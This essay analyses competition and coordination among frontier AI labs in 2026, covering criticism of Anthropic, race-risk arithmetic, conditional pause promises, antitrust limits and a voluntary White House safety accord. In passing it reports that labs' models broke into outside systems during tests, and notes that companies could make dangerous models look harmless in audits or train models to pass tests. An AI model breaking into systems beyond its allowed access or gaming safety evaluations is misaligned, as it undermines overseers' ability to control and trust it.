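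The signatories listed in Constantin (2026), *‘Not a safe AI company’*, include AI safety researchers, people who want AI built as fast as possible, Nobel laureates and Fields medalists. They agree that Anthropic is dangerous but would probably disagree about what it should do instead. Some also have ties to competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, has advised that company on safety. These ties are a reason to check the charges but don't justify dismissing them.

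The charge about self-improving AI is well founded. Anthropic has warned about the danger of such AI and, in Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus, told investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but the signatories are wrong to say it did so "quietly", since it published the new policy and a long explanation on the same day. The statement gives no details of the lobbying.

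Anthropic's defenders can reply that even an unsafe company may be safer than whichever one would replace it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, accepts much of the criticism but thinks the company is trying its best. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

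The case for a careful leader therefore depends on how much more careful it is than its rivals. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded AI developers on their plans to control extremely capable AI, and Anthropic's D was the highest grade. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, as OpenAI's had. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that Anthropic's policies focus on future catastrophes and neglect present harms, such as criminals using Claude for fraud.

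A company that is only slightly more careful than its rivals can raise the overall risk by joining the race if its presence makes everyone hurry. Suppose AI causes a disaster with probability 10% if the careful company wins and 15% if a rival does. Without the careful company, the risk is 15%. If it competes and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls to 12.5%. But if its presence makes the race closer and adds 3 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 15.5%, which is higher than if it had stayed out. No one has measured these numbers for real labs. Anthropic's argument for competing would be more convincing if the company estimated how much its own products and research have sped up its competitors.

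### Does a laggard have no influence?

This is the weakest of the three claims. Some safety research does require the strongest models, because some behavior appears only in them. A lab that falls far behind also loses customers and the money that pays for its researchers. But a company can be somewhat behind the leader and still have influence, as Meta did in METR's first assessment of frontier models. Meta and SpaceX also signed the White House Accord in September, when neither had one of the best models.

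Organizations without a frontier model can also have influence. METR's staff examine models that they could not afford to train, and the Center for AI Safety's criticism of Anthropic attracted worldwide attention. A developer that used to lead would probably have more influence than either for some time, because its staff would know how the best models were made.

Slowing down can put pressure on rivals. After OpenAI announced its pause, journalists asked whether Anthropic would do the same, and Anthropic soon disclosed what it had already stopped. It had slowed down because of its own incidents, but OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged it to say so publicly. If Anthropic had announced a pause first, OpenAI would presumably have faced the same questions.

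At most, then, the need for influence justifies staying fairly close to the front. A lab three months behind can still study advanced models, advise governments and sell most of its products. A three-month lead helps safety mainly if the lab is willing to use some of that time for precautions. Anthropic accepted this in its February policy, where it promised to delay a very capable model if the company has a clear lead.

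### Promises that depend on a rival

A lab could give up less by slowing down if it knew how its rivals would respond. The gain from cheating on an arrangement to slow down together depends largely on how long the other labs take to notice. A two-week head start is worth little, but a six-month head start lets a lab's model complete tasks more than three times as long as its rivals' models can.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. It made this promise because it worried that the last stage of the race would leave no time for precautions. It planned to work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

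This promise is valuable if rivals believe it. A leader that expects help from the company behind it has less reason to hurry, and in race models a follower that doesn't mind losing makes the leader more careful. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and close to building AGI. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's president was talking about the start of the AGI era and Anthropic had a higher-scoring model, but the two companies were still competing hard. OpenAI could say that it doubted its own estimate of when AGI would arrive, or that it doubted Anthropic's safety. If it continues to compete, it keeps its customers and its chance of retaking the lead, and risks only some embarrassment.

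Other clauses let a lab adjust its safeguards to match its rivals' conduct. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections. Anthropic's February policy works mostly in the other direction, with two promises to delay a highly capable model:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
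- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against one careless rival. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and not all its competitors would be careful, so it would be free to continue. Yet a leader is under the most pressure to cut corners in this kind of race. The promises are weakened further because they require clear evidence, which is hard to get when labs keep their best models private. Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell which case it was in.

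The clauses may matter soon, because Anthropic could be close to its own threshold for a highly capable model. In February, it defined such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, though it used a different baseline and didn't attribute all of the acceleration to AI.

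Under OpenAI's rule, a lab could still gain by relaxing first, because it would save testing time until its rivals noticed and relaxed too. The threat of rivals relaxing in response might deter a company that cares about the overall risk, but not one that cares only about its own speed, and carrying it out makes everyone less safe. Under Anthropic's promises, a lab could defect most easily by deciding that the evidence isn't clear enough. Regular outside review of rivals' safeguards would make that harder.

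### What cooperation requires

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield when all three worked with OpenAI, identifies five conditions that help labs cooperate. It helps if companies trust one another, gain a lot if everyone is careful, lose a lot if nobody is, lose little by being careful alone, and gain little by being careless alone.

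A simple example shows how these conditions work together. Two labs agree to slow down, and each then decides whether to keep its word. The numbers are one lab's payoffs:

| The lab's choice | Rival keeps its word | Rival breaks its word |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its word | 8 | 0 |
| Break its word | 6 | 3 |

If the lab thinks its rival will keep its word with probability p, it expects a payoff of 8p from keeping its own word and 6p + 3(1 − p) from breaking it. Keeping its word is better when p is above 60%. If the payoff for keeping its word when the rival doesn't rises from 0 to 2, perhaps because customers sign longer contracts, the threshold falls to about 33%. But if the payoff for breaking its word while the rival keeps to the deal is 9 instead of 6, the lab does better by breaking its word whatever p is.

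That last case is a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Trust alone can't solve it, so somebody has to reduce the reward for cheating. The labs' requests for government help suggest they see their situation this way, or at least that they don't trust each other enough. Fortune's (2026) report on the employees' letter also stressed the need to verify that a slowdown is happening and to apply the same rules to every company at once.

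Askell and colleagues recommended correcting false beliefs about rivals, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of AI development to outside oversight, and rewarding companies that meet high safety standards. Joint research on monitoring is probably the easiest place to start, since every lab benefits when models are easier to control. But a company could still use its partners' results, withhold its own, and move the researchers this frees up to work on more capable models. Outside oversight reduces the gain from secret cheating. Rewards such as government contracts could offset some of the gain from open cheating, but a large enough lead would be worth more than most contracts.

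*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper published by GovAI, proposes that developers stop certain work when a model fails a safety test and resume only when it meets agreed thresholds. In one version, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In another, they agree in advance to pause. In a third, they hire the same auditor and all pause if any company's model fails. The strictest version legally requires testing and pausing.

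If a pause is voluntary, a company that keeps training can gain the full head start. If the companies agreed in advance to pause, the others can complain about a company that breaks the agreement, but it may gain months if they can't see its training runs. A shared auditor shortens the time before they find out, though companies can try to make dangerous models look harmless in tests or do the riskiest work outside the audit. If the law requires the pause, violators also face penalties, and a company could then gain mainly by hiding work or moving it to a country without the law.

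### Limits set by competition law

Rival companies can't simply agree to delay their products. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. A joint decision to stop releasing better models could look like an agreement to restrict supply, and such agreements usually leave customers with worse products or higher prices.

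An agreement between AI companies to pause development may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public, but the court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could argue that a short, narrow pause for safety testing is different, but they would be taking a legal risk.

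Each company can still pause on its own. Companies can also share safety research and help write technical standards, provided they don't use this work to coordinate prices or release dates. Lawmakers could create an antitrust exemption or order all companies to pause. This is probably why Anthropic asked in September for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" instead of proposing a private deal with OpenAI.

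The legal risk also makes cheating more attractive. A court won't enforce an illegal agreement, so a company that kept to it could not sue one that broke it. Companies might avoid writing down the terms, which would make it harder to prove what each had promised. The defector would keep its head start and could say that its lawyers had told it to withdraw.

### Common standards and the White House Accord

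An outside body could set the rules so that competitors wouldn't have to agree among themselves. In 2025, Demis Hassabis suggested an international agency that would watch for unsafe AI projects, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. By February 2026, he and Amodei had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Altman has since called for common standards for training, testing and monitoring.

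A standards body would help most if it could inspect unreleased models and large training runs. If it tested only finished products, a company could meet every standard and still rush to build more advanced models in private. Companies would also have a reason to train models to pass the body's tests, as they already do with public benchmarks. A developer in a country that refused to join could keep any lead it gained, so the body would need members from every country with a frontier lab, including China.

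The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is more modest. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the controls include protection against AI systems gaining access to places they shouldn't. It also reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and, at the same event, backed a rapid expansion of data centers.

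In December the White House gave the companies until the end of the year to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so each company will choose its auditor before it knows the standards the auditor is supposed to check it against.

None of the reported terms requires a company to train more slowly or delay a release, so a signatory can develop models as fast as it can without violating the pact. It could also save time and money by choosing a lenient auditor or giving its safety team little authority, and it would face no legal penalty because the pact is voluntary. Public audit reports written to a common standard would at least let rivals see which companies did this. The reports could also make a later agreement to slow down easier to verify, if auditors could inspect training runs as well as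 company paperwork.
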